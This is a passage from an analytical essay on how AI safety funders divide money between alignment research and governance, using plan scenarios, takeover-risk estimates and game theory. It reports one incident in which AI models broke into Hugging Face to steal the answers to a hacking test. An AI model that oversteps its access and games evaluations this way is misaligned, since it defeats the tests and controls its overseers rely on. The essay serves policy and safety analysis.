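| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | A quick and perhaps "janky" handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little, with limited computing power | Getting safety research out of AI systems, and a plausibly safe handoff |
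| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Raising political will |

A handoff means letting AI systems manage further AI development, including the safety research and the building of their successors.

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, with the other plans in between. He thinks people should mainly work on Plans C and D, because he considers how likely each plan is as well as how dangerous. He stresses that AI companies' staff and leaders can improve the safety work within a plan and persuade their own company to give that work more time and computing power, which amounts to moving from Plan E to D or from D to C.

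### What each step up is worth

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, compares nearly the same plans. Greenblatt is one of its six authors. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the estimates from one of the scenario's supplements, written by Eli Lifland. In the next table, the risks and the chances of a great future are Lifland's medians, and the last column gives the range across five of the authors.

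| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
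| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

The risk falls by 15 percentage points from Plan D to Plan C, by 10 from C to B and by 22 from B to A. The plans are ranked by political will, but the sizes of the steps between them are unknown, so these figures don't show that governance has increasing returns. A treaty between the US and China may take far more political will than all the other steps together.

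It is harder to say how much better research could reduce risk within a plan. The supplement gives Plan D 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A a million, or 5,000 times as many. If these extra researcher-years explain the whole fall in risk from 75 to 28 per cent, and each doubling removes the same fraction of the cumulative hazard, then the hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.33 over about 12 doublings, or about 11 per cent per doubling. Doubling the researchers under Plan D would then lower the risk only from 75 to 71 per cent, and matching the fall in risk from moving to Plan C would take nearly 12 times as many researchers.

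In one way, this gives the researchers too much credit, because Plan A also has more time and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. But the first few doublings may well achieve more than later ones, so 4 points could be too low for a field of 200 people. Finding another 200 researchers may also be much easier than changing the policy of a company that is winning a race.

### Why the less safe plans attract more effort

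Suppose a research programme could cut the risk of takeover under any one plan by a tenth. The next table multiplies that reduction by the paper's estimate of the probability that the plan happens.

| Plan the research is for | Fall in risk if that plan happens | Fall in overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 points | 0.1–0.4 points |
| B | 5.0 points | 0.4–0.8 points |
| C+ | 5.5 points | 0.4–1.4 points |
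| C | 6.0 points | 0.6–1.2 points |
| D | 7.5 points | 1.9–3.8 points |

Plan D comes first because it leaves the most risk to remove and all five authors who gave odds thought it the most likely plan. This ranking supports Greenblatt's allocation, but only if cutting the risk by a tenth is equally achievable under every plan. A company that spends 1 per cent of its resources on safety may ignore most of what outside researchers find. If the programme could cut the risk under Plan D by only a hundredth, it would lower the overall risk by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, less than it would if aimed at Plan C.

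The odds can also be used to compare research with campaigning. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.47 points. If Plan D has a 25 per cent chance of happening, as Lifland estimates, cutting its risk by a tenth lowers the overall risk by 1.9 points, about the same as making Plan A 4 points more likely. A 4-point increase would be large for a plan to which the authors give odds of 3 to 15 per cent.

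Even without a takeover, the future can go badly. In Lifland's figures, 58 per cent of the futures without a takeover are great under Plan A, but only 40 per cent under Plan D. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that even if companies aligned their AI systems, a tiny group of people could end up in control of the world's only superintelligences. If research removed the risk of takeover under Plan D, and 40 per cent of futures were still great, the chance of a great future would be 40 per cent. That is slightly lower than the roughly 42 per cent chance under Plan A, which includes a 28 per cent risk of takeover. Alignment research can't replace governance here, because making an AI system obey its owner doesn't limit what the owner can do with it.

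### One risk figure for each plan

A funder would need to know how the risk changes when research improves and the politics stay the same. Lifland's table can't show this because research and governance increase together from one plan to the next. The 47-point difference between Plans D and A is the combined effect of a treaty, a longer takeoff, a million researcher-years and a great deal of computing power.

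The table therefore can't show whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes either. That would take two more figures, one for Plan A's research under Plan D's politics and one for Plan D's research under Plan A's politics. In the next table, the first and last rows are Lifland's and the middle ones are invented.

| Chance of avoiding takeover | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D's research and politics | 25% | 25% |
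| Plan A's research, Plan D's politics | 35% | 60% |
| Plan D's research, Plan A's politics | 30% | 50% |
| Plan A's research and politics | 72% | 72% |

In the first column, the improvements add 10 and 5 points separately and 47 together. In the second, they add 35 and 25 separately, and the sum of 60 is more than they add together. Both columns are consistent with Lifland's table.

Some of these combinations are barely possible. Plan D's takeoff lasts about a year, so a million researcher-years would require a million researchers working at once. Much of governance's role in Plan A is to provide time for research, as in the models of delay.

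The authors also disagree more than a median can show. For Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20 per cent, Halstead at about a third, Lifland and Dean at about half, and Larsen and Kokotajlo at roughly 70 per cent. This range is wider than the gap between Lifland's estimates for Plans D and A. The authors with the highest estimates presumably doubt that a few months would be enough for a safety team that the scenario describes as too small, too rushed and too optimistic about its own work.

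Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 45 per cent under Plan D and 20 per cent under Plan C, so he thinks moving from D to C would cut the risk by about 25 points. His Plan C figure is also close to the lowest estimate any author gave for Plan A, 19 per cent, although the figures come from different parts of the project and their assumptions vary a little. If estimates like these are right, a company that uses its lead well achieves most of what a treaty would, which makes it much easier to justify concentrating on Plans C and D. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo or Larsen has less reason to do so.

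The 19 per cent estimate is well above the 7 per cent Greenblatt gave for his own Plan A in 2025. The plans differ, since his allowed about ten years for safety work and the later one has a takeoff of about six years, but the higher estimate implies that even a successful treaty would not be safe.

### Different research for different plans

Representing research with a single variable R assumes that a year of safety work is equally useful to everyone who might use it, but the plans need different kinds of work. Researchers who have a decade can try to understand alignment well enough to be confident in it, and regulators can wait for them. If researchers have only a few months, they need existing methods that work tolerably well and can make AI systems trustworthy enough to continue the research.

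Greenblatt and Larsen supplemented the scenario with a roadmap for a responsible company in Plan C. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, it assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months and normally has the company pause when its AI systems are just capable enough to take over AI development and safety research. Pausing that late lets the company use the most helpful AI systems it can still supervise. A company with a larger lead could pause earlier and still have enough time for the final stage. Under Plan D, the safety team may have no power to stop training, so it might have to wait for more capable systems to finish even basic preparations.

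Some projects make sense only with a lot of time. One example in the roadmap is copying human minds into computers so that people could keep up with AI. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, and rates it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C. Larsen (2026), in the post *Plan A*, similarly warns that many of the research topics he proposes are relevant only if something like Plan A has already slowed AI down massively.

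Whether governance and research are substitutes or complements therefore depends on which research a funder buys. Suppose a campaign moves ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, so that D falls from 30 to 20 per cent and A rises from 5 to 15. The programme that cuts Plan D's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.5 points instead of 2.25, while the one for Plan A is worth 0.42 instead of 0.14. The campaign is a substitute for the Plan D research and a complement to the Plan A research, so combining the two programmes as "research" would mix a negative cross-partial with a positive one.

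Work on verification is different again, because it can help bring about a better plan. Under the roadmap, a company in Plan C would use its AI systems to design better ways of checking international agreements and to demonstrate the dangers to governments. If that worked, the company might end up in Plan A or B, with more time than it had expected.

### Aiming for Plan A directly

In *AI 2040*, the US and China reach an agreement in 2029, just before AI research would have become fully automated. They count the world's AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and temporarily stop all new training. Development restarts in 2030 with almost all AI research open to the public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Development pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and the careful approach to superintelligence resumes in 2040.

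The authors recommend Plan A but don't predict it. They give it poor odds, but they don't want to advocate another strategy with such a high chance of human extinction or global dictatorship, even if that strategy is the lesser evil. They would rather ask for "something that is actually good", and they write that it can happen if enough people do the same. On this argument, the odds of Plan A depend partly on how many people ask for it, so a funder shouldn't treat them as fixed.

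Greenblatt's two positions are compatible. The scenario is advice to governments, while his earlier essay is about where people's efforts would do the most good given that governments may not follow such advice. The domestic rules that the AI Futures Project proposed a month later could be a first step from the situation described in the essay toward the policies recommended in the scenario.

A stricter option, Plan S, would stop the development of more capable AI indefinitely. The Plan A scenario is sympathetic to this option and says it might be better than Plan A. Its main concern is that the agreement would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have had less to work with while capabilities were frozen, so the race would restart with less safety progress than under Plan A. Past a certain point, then, stricter governance may reduce the research needed if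 governance fails. Plan A could also collapse, which the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the scenario, considers its biggest risk. He notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post wanted to restrict the spread of AI research instead of publishing it. The commenter put the chance of extinction or a loss of human control at 98 per cent if the major companies continued roughly as they have, and had more hope for theoretical work that needs very little computing power. On that view, most of the research in Plan A has negative marginal value. Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to them if the political will appeared.

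### Preparing for the plan that people don't want

The dispute over how to divide effort between the plans sharpened in autumn 2026. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) groups the options into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, in which the careful companies stop together and use their joint lead to work on alignment. He would work as hard as possible for the pause but keep Plan C ready as a backup. He objects to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that careful companies should stop now whatever their rivals do, because it would give up the backup for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

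Lifland's figures illustrate the trade-off. If Plan C has a 15 per cent chance of happening, and would turn out as badly as Plan D without preparation, then losing the preparation adds 2.25 percentage points to the overall risk. To offset that, stopping now would have to move about 5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Nobody knows whether it would, but that is more than an infinitesimal increase in Plan A's probability.

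Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is in practice the same as the openly domineering plans of people who want their own side to win. Both call for a group that considers itself good to build dangerous AI as fast as possible. A company needs a lead before it can use one, and the work that creates the lead also speeds up the race. Preparing for Plan C can therefore make Plan A less likely, an effect that the calculation above does not include.

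In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated a similar choice about how to divide money and effort. They revised their statements in response to each other until both agreed to stop, and their positions ended up much closer together.

The leading company may also have little lead to use for safety work. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic would probably have less than a month, well short of the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C. The AI Futures Project had forecast gaps of three to nine months between the leading companies in 2025, but its review of those forecasts found gaps of zero to two months. At the learning rate in Gan's model, and ignoring the danger of waiting, nine months of safety research would lower a 75 per cent risk to 47 per cent, while one month would lower it only to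 72 per cent. Research might go faster if the pause came late, when more capable AI systems could help. But evenly matched companies can gain more time only by agreeing to stop together, so even Plan C may need an enforceable agreement.

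## What a funder misses by holding the other input fixed

A funder choosing between research and governance usually asks how much good another dollar would do in each, with everything else held fixed. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety, describes this as its usual approach in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar does about the same amount of good in any of its funds, and shifts money when one fund offers more.

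This method relies on marginal values, each calculated with the other input held fixed. This often does little harm, but it can mislead a funder in four ways. The funder may conclude that neither input is worth buying, rely on an outdated estimate of the other input's level, overlook how other people will respond, or take credit for a benefit that another funder also claims.

### When neither grant seems worth making

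Suppose the weakest-link form holds and R = G = 4. A fifth unit of research or governance alone adds nothing, but adding both raises the output by 1. A funder who assesses the two grants separately will reject both.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this kind of reasoning "myopic marginalism". In their example, a farmer's field is full of rocks, each too heavy for one person to lift but light enough for two. If she sees that the first worker would lift nothing and expects the same of the next, she never hires anyone.

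The problem is less severe when one input can partly replace the other. The table shows the gain from extra units under different functional forms, starting from R = G = 4 with equal weights.

| Form | One more R | One more G | One more of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Multiplicative | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| ρ = −1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 |
| ρ = −10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Weakest-link | 0 | 0 | 1 |

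Even at ρ = −10, where the inputs can hardly replace each other, the separate gains add up to about half of the joint gain. If the grants are a tenth as large, the separate gains add up to 93 per cent of it. So only funders who make large grants, or who face a literal weakest link, are likely to miss much of the joint gain.

A single funder who notices the problem can buy both inputs, but solving it is harder for two funders who each pay for only one. Suppose a unit of either input costs $10 million, and both funders value a unit of output at $30 million. The table shows the net value of each combination of choices, in millions of dollars.

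| | Governance fund stays put | Governance fund adds a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Research fund stays put | 0 | −10 |
| Research fund adds a unit | −10 | +10 |

If each fund takes the other's budget as given, neither raises its own, because doing so alone would waste $10 million. Game theorists call this a minimum-effort game. Any level that both funds have reached, such as 4, 5 or 10, is stable, so they can stay at a low level for years without either making an obvious mistake.

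The funds are in a better position than racing companies, which would each profit from breaking a pledge to slow down. Once both funds have promised to add a unit, neither gains by backing out. One fund can also publicly go first. Once research has reached 5, another unit of governance adds a full unit of output, so the governance fund has good reason to follow if it can find something to pay for. Even without a promise, adding a unit is a good bet for either fund if the chance that the other will do the same is more than one in three.

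### Grants that pay off years later

In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a students' side project that later became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and it reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The value of their work depends on today's laws and company rules, which nobody could have observed in 2019.

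Suppose a grant will raise research's chance of success by ten percentage points in five years. Governance has a 10 per cent chance of success now and will have a 40 per cent chance by then. If avoiding a catastrophe takes both, the grant is worth 4 points, but a funder who uses today's figure for governance will value it at 1. If either is enough, the grant is worth 6 points, but the same funder will value it at 9. A funder who doesn't know which case applies therefore can't tell whether using today's figure overvalues or undervalues the grant.

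Under the weakest-link form, a grant that looks worthless at today's levels can have value once the funder accounts for growth in the other input. If R = G = 4 today, an extra unit of research adds nothing now. But if it arrives in three years, and governance has a 60 per cent chance of reaching at least 5 by then, its expected value is 0.6, assuming no other growth in research.

The forecast of governance should also depend on the grant. A slow research project is more likely to finish before dangerous AI arrives if governments have slowed development, so a project that finishes in time will probably do so in a world with stronger governance than average. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an international slowdown, and the project has an 80 per cent chance of finishing in time with a slowdown and 20 per cent without one. Its results would lower the risk by 10 points with a slowdown,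 because governments would then enforce them, and by 1 point without one.

| What the funder assumes | Expected fall in risk |
|---|---|
| No slowdown, as at present | 0.2 points |
| A 30% chance of a slowdown, whether or not the project finishes | 1.4 points |
| A 30% chance of a slowdown, which also helps the project to finish | 2.5 points |

The last row is correct. If the project finishes in time, there is a 63 per cent chance that there has been a slowdown. Greenblatt's advice to work mainly on Plans C and D also depends on a forecast of political will, so a funder who holds politics fixed at Plan E would reach quite different conclusions.

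Both inputs are changing quickly. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If all technical safety research had grown by the same factor, the marginal value of governance work would have risen by 85 per cent under the multiplicative form with equal exponents. The increase was surely smaller, since other funders and the companies themselves also pay for research, but a 2024 estimate of that value would still have been out of date within a year.

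### How companies and governments respond

If governance changes in response to research, the full effect of a little more research is

dY/dR = ∂Y/∂R + ∂Y/∂G × dG/dR

The first term is the marginal value of research. The second is the effect of any change that research causes in governance, which a funder who holds governance fixed leaves out. A grant may also change how much other people spend on research, so funding one unit of research doesn't necessarily raise R by one unit.

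A September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum described how a company might respond when a charity funds safety work. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety, such as protecting their brand and avoiding lawsuits. In the post's simplified model, they spend on safety until the last dollar brings in only as much as a dollar spent on making AI more capable. Suppose a company reaches that point at $50 million. If a charity then pays for $10 million of the same work, the company needs to spend only $40 million, and it will probably put most of the $10 million it saves into capabilities. The charity has added almost nothing to safety and may have sped up the AI race a little.

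The post lists three exceptions. Some safety work does little for a company's profits but a lot to prevent an existential catastrophe, and companies wouldn't otherwise do much of it. People who care about safety may also do the work better than those who only want good scores on visible measures. Finally, some companies may spend more on safety than their commercial interests require.

Outside work probably doesn't completely replace companies' own work, even when it is useful to them. Companies have to hear about it and trust it, and they need their own staff to apply it. A good published method can also make a company's own safety spending more productive, which leads the company to spend more. Suppose that $100 million would lower the risk by 3 points if spent on research and by 2 points if spent on governance, assuming no one else responds. Research is still the better choice unless companies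 cut their own work by more than a third of what the funder pays for.

This supports the advice of Guest and colleagues to fund work that companies have little reason to do. But companies may also have little reason to use the results, so the research they are least likely to do themselves could be the research that depends most on governance.

The other response in the post is to visible incidents, which make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk and so lead to more safety work and regulation. Incidents then become rarer and awareness fades. The writer compared this to a jerky thermostat that can respond late or too strongly. The response also keeps safety only at a level that looks adequate, which may be far too low if AI systems hide their intentions. It stops working once AI systems can take over the world, because a failure might then be a takeover rather than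 just a warning.

The writer's main example was the Hugging Face incident, the escape that led OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking with reduced safeguards. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

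OpenAI reacted much as the thermostat model predicts. It introduced strict controls on its computer systems "at the cost of research velocity" and promised stronger protections for future training and tests. The effect on governments is harder to judge because people were already debating regulation before July, and OpenAI had published its own blueprint in June. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared a week after the disclosure, and the White House Accord about two months after.

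This example, with invented numbers, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose some safety work lowers the chance of a serious but contained incident from 40 per cent to 20 per cent. A strong law has a 50 per cent chance of passing after such an incident and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, and would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The safety work then lowers the chance of the law from 26 per cent to 18 per cent, which raises the risk of catastrophe by 1.6 points. If the work also directly lowers that risk by 3 points, it is still worth doing, but its net benefit is 1.4 points, about half of what a funder would estimate by holding governance fixed.

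This doesn't mean people should let incidents happen, since incidents hurt people and nobody can be sure the next one will stay small. The funder could instead pay for advocacy that makes the law's passage less dependent on an incident. If the law had a 40 per cent chance of passing without one, the same safety work would lower its overall chance only from 44 per cent to 42, and the added risk would be 0.4 points. In this example, advocacy makes the safety work more valuable.

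Opponents can respond to advocacy too. In an appendix, the post's writer accepted that technology companies would probably lobby more if donors paid for more policy work. But the writer thought this would cost the companies money, and that advocates have an advantage because they are right and people distrust technology companies. Returns to lobbying probably also diminish, so companies may not be able to fully cancel the advocates' progress. If a large incident happened, groups with plans ready could suddenly have a lot of influence.

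A simple contest model gives some support to the point about diminishing returns. Suppose the chance that a bill passes equals the advocates' share of all lobbying money. If the advocates spend $10 million and the companies spend $40 million, the chance is 20 per cent. If the advocates double their spending and the companies don't respond, it rises to 33 per cent. But companies with $250 million at stake would do best to raise their spending to about $51 million, which would bring the chance down to 28 per cent. Getting it back to 20 per cent would require them to spend $80 million, which is more than it would be worth to them. A funder who allows for such responses when judging advocacy but not research will favour research too much, though it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and favour advocacy too much.

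### Two funders who claim the same benefit

Suppose a research fund pays $10 million for a safety test that works, and a governance fund pays $10 million for a campaign that makes the test compulsory. Together the grants produce a benefit worth $30 million, and each fund can truthfully say that there would have been no benefit without its grant. If each therefore credits its own $10 million with the full $30 million, their claims add up to $60 million, twice the actual benefit.

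Double counting can lead to bad grants as well as inflated reports. If the benefit is worth only $15 million, each fund that expects the other to pay still weighs the full $15 million against only its own $10 million. Both go ahead, and together they spend $20 million for a $15 million benefit. Holding the other input fixed can therefore make two funds spend too much as well as too little.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could arrive. If either the research fund or the governance fund comes first, it adds nothing, and the other then adds $30 million. Each fund averages $15 million, and the two shares add up to the actual benefit. When the benefit is only $15 million, each fund's share is $7.5 million, so neither should spend $10 million on it.

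The next table compares this with two other ways in which the grants could combine. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| How the grants combine | Benefit of either grant alone | Benefit of both | Total claimed, if each fund counts what would be lost without it | Shapley value of each fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Benefits add up | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Either suffices | 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

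The Shapley value is the same in every row, although the best decisions differ. Where either grant suffices, a fund's Shapley value of $15 million exceeds its cost of $10 million, yet the second grant is wasted. So the Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit, but a fund still has to find out what the other fund will do.

Shapley values are also hard to calculate in practice because, as Côté and Steuwer point out, a funder has to know what each possible group of contributors would achieve. The farmer knows that it takes two people to lift a rock, but nobody has this knowledge for campaigns against entrenched social practices. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up, but nobody could have said in advance how large that minority had to be.

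Côté and Steuwer discuss aid to poor countries, but a campaign for an AI treaty has the same problem, since nobody knows which additional country or senator would be decisive. For research and governance as a whole, a funder would need to know what each would achieve alone, but Lifland's estimates for Plans A to D don't include this. Côté and Steuwer add that even unreliable estimates of Shapley values may reliably favour some programmes over others. A rough guess at what each combination would achieve is probably better than letting every funder claim the full amount.

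The question of credit comes up even within research, because several funders often support the same organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among one research group's supporters. If each funder believed that the group would have failed to expand without its contribution, they could easily count the same research several times.

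### How the main funders divide their money

The mix of research and governance spending is hard to observe because the largest funders don't report their spending in those categories. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from August 2026, gives rough totals, many of them estimates, for AI safety grants. The next table lists the largest totals alongside each funder's stated priorities.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it pays for |
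|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | Technical safety, security, training and policy |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Research and policy |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Preventing misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Mostly reducing existential risk from AI |

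*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and another grant of more than $70 million went to Redwood Research, a technical group.

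None of this shows how much went to governance. Field-building can train policy staff as well as researchers. In May, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker had expected about $1 billion from its main donor for all its AI grants, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The later figure is at least as large but covers only part of the work, so the budget had probably grown, and subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the amount for governance. The known large grants suggest that most of the money goes to research, but policy groups generally need less money than research groups that buy a lot of computing power, so a small share for governance isn't necessarily a mistake.

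Other funders pay for both technical safety and governance work from the same budget. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says the organisation directed over $50 million in 2025, and describes policy work on AI governance in the US and Europe alongside research on what AI systems can do. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, for work ranging from engineering to advocacy. Longview doesn't give percentages for technical or governance work. EA Funds is starting a fund that will focus mainly on technical safety and governance together.

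The Survival and Flourishing Fund seems more interested in governance than most funders. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the priorities of its donor, Jaan Tallinn, include speed limits, liability laws, off-switches and certification of data centres, as well as some technical projects.

Coefficient Giving's expected budget is more than half of the bulletin's 2026 total, even though that total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. A fund with $30 million can reasonably take Coefficient Giving's choices as given, but Coefficient Giving can't treat the field's mix as fixed because its own decisions largely determine it.

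Coefficient Giving also divides the work between teams. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, it gave US AI policy to a new managing director while another team kept AI governance elsewhere and international policy. Technical safety has its own team. Specialists can probably judge grants in their own area better, but they could also end up in the minimum-effort game if each team plans around the others' current budgets. Teams with shared leadership can avoid this more easily than separate organisations can.

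### When the last dollar is a good guide

Marginal analysis is right for a small donor facing smooth returns, and Shulman's reply to Melchin holds within AI safety too. If research and governance each receive $100 million and multiply with equal exponents, the gains from adding $1 million to each separately sum to 99.75 per cent of the gain from adding $1 million to both together. If the addition is $50 million each, the share falls to 90 per cent.

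Large funders can also use marginal values to check their budgets. If returns are smooth and the funder buys some of both inputs, then at the best split the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good, even when research and governance are strong complements. When they are complements, spending more on one raises the marginal value of the other, so the funder has to compare the two again after each change to the budget.

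Comparing returns on the last dollar fails where returns are lumpy. The last dollar spent on the farmer's first worker achieves nothing, and neither does the last dollar spent on a campaign that leaves a bill one vote short. These returns are equal, but that doesn't show that the money was well allocated. Côté and Steuwer accept that past returns are a good guide for goods such as bednets, where one more net does about as much good as the last, but they object to using the same method for political and social change.

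Marginal analysis has another advantage. Coefficient Giving notes that a funder who supports anything above a fixed standard of cost-effectiveness doesn't need a grand strategy, and can stay open to grantees who know their own field better. A funder who plans every combination in advance may end up treating grantees as subcontractors. But many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far better than the weakest grant it was willing to make. For these grants, its staff first had to recruit a founder or practically create an organisation, and they would not have found those opportunities by comparing the last dollar in each fund.

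### Pairs, forecasts and promises

A funder can correct for most of these errors by estimating the value of some grants in pairs, which means estimating the outcome with neither grant, with each grant alone, and with both. Suppose a testing method would lower the risk by 0.1 points alone, a campaign to require such tests would lower it by 0.2 points alone, and the two together would lower it by 1 point. The funder should then compare the full 1-point reduction with the cost of both grants, and not credit either grant with all of it.

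Nobody could do this for every combination. Coefficient Giving's website lists 226 AI safety grants for 2025, which make more than 25,000 pairs. The grants in most pairs hardly interact, so it makes sense to look only at pairs of large grants where one depends on the other, such as a method for verifying chip use and an agreement that would rely on it.

For any grant that will take years to produce results, the funder should also write down the probable level of the other input by then, and how companies and governments might respond. This forecast will often be wrong, but using today's level is also a forecast, because it assumes that nothing will change.

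Funders can coordinate simply by telling each other what they have already decided. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why apparently good organisations still lacked money when Coefficient Giving had so much. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some of them might have just received a large grant that others hadn't yet heard about. Another commenter suggested that the two funders share this kind of information.

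Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, goes further by running a shared process for several donors, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors. Funders can also make conditional promises. If the research fund in the minimum-effort game offers $10 million on condition that the governance fund does the same, neither risks paying alone, and they can assess the two grants together at their full cost of $20 million. Still, funders shouldn't merge all their decisions. Some grantees deliberately seek several funders, and a second funder can support a good project that the first has misjudged.

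Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, so a month spent studying how two grants interact could delay about $2.5 million of other grants. That much delay is reasonable before committing $160 million to alignment research whose results might go unused without a law, but it is far too much for a pair of $100,000 grants.
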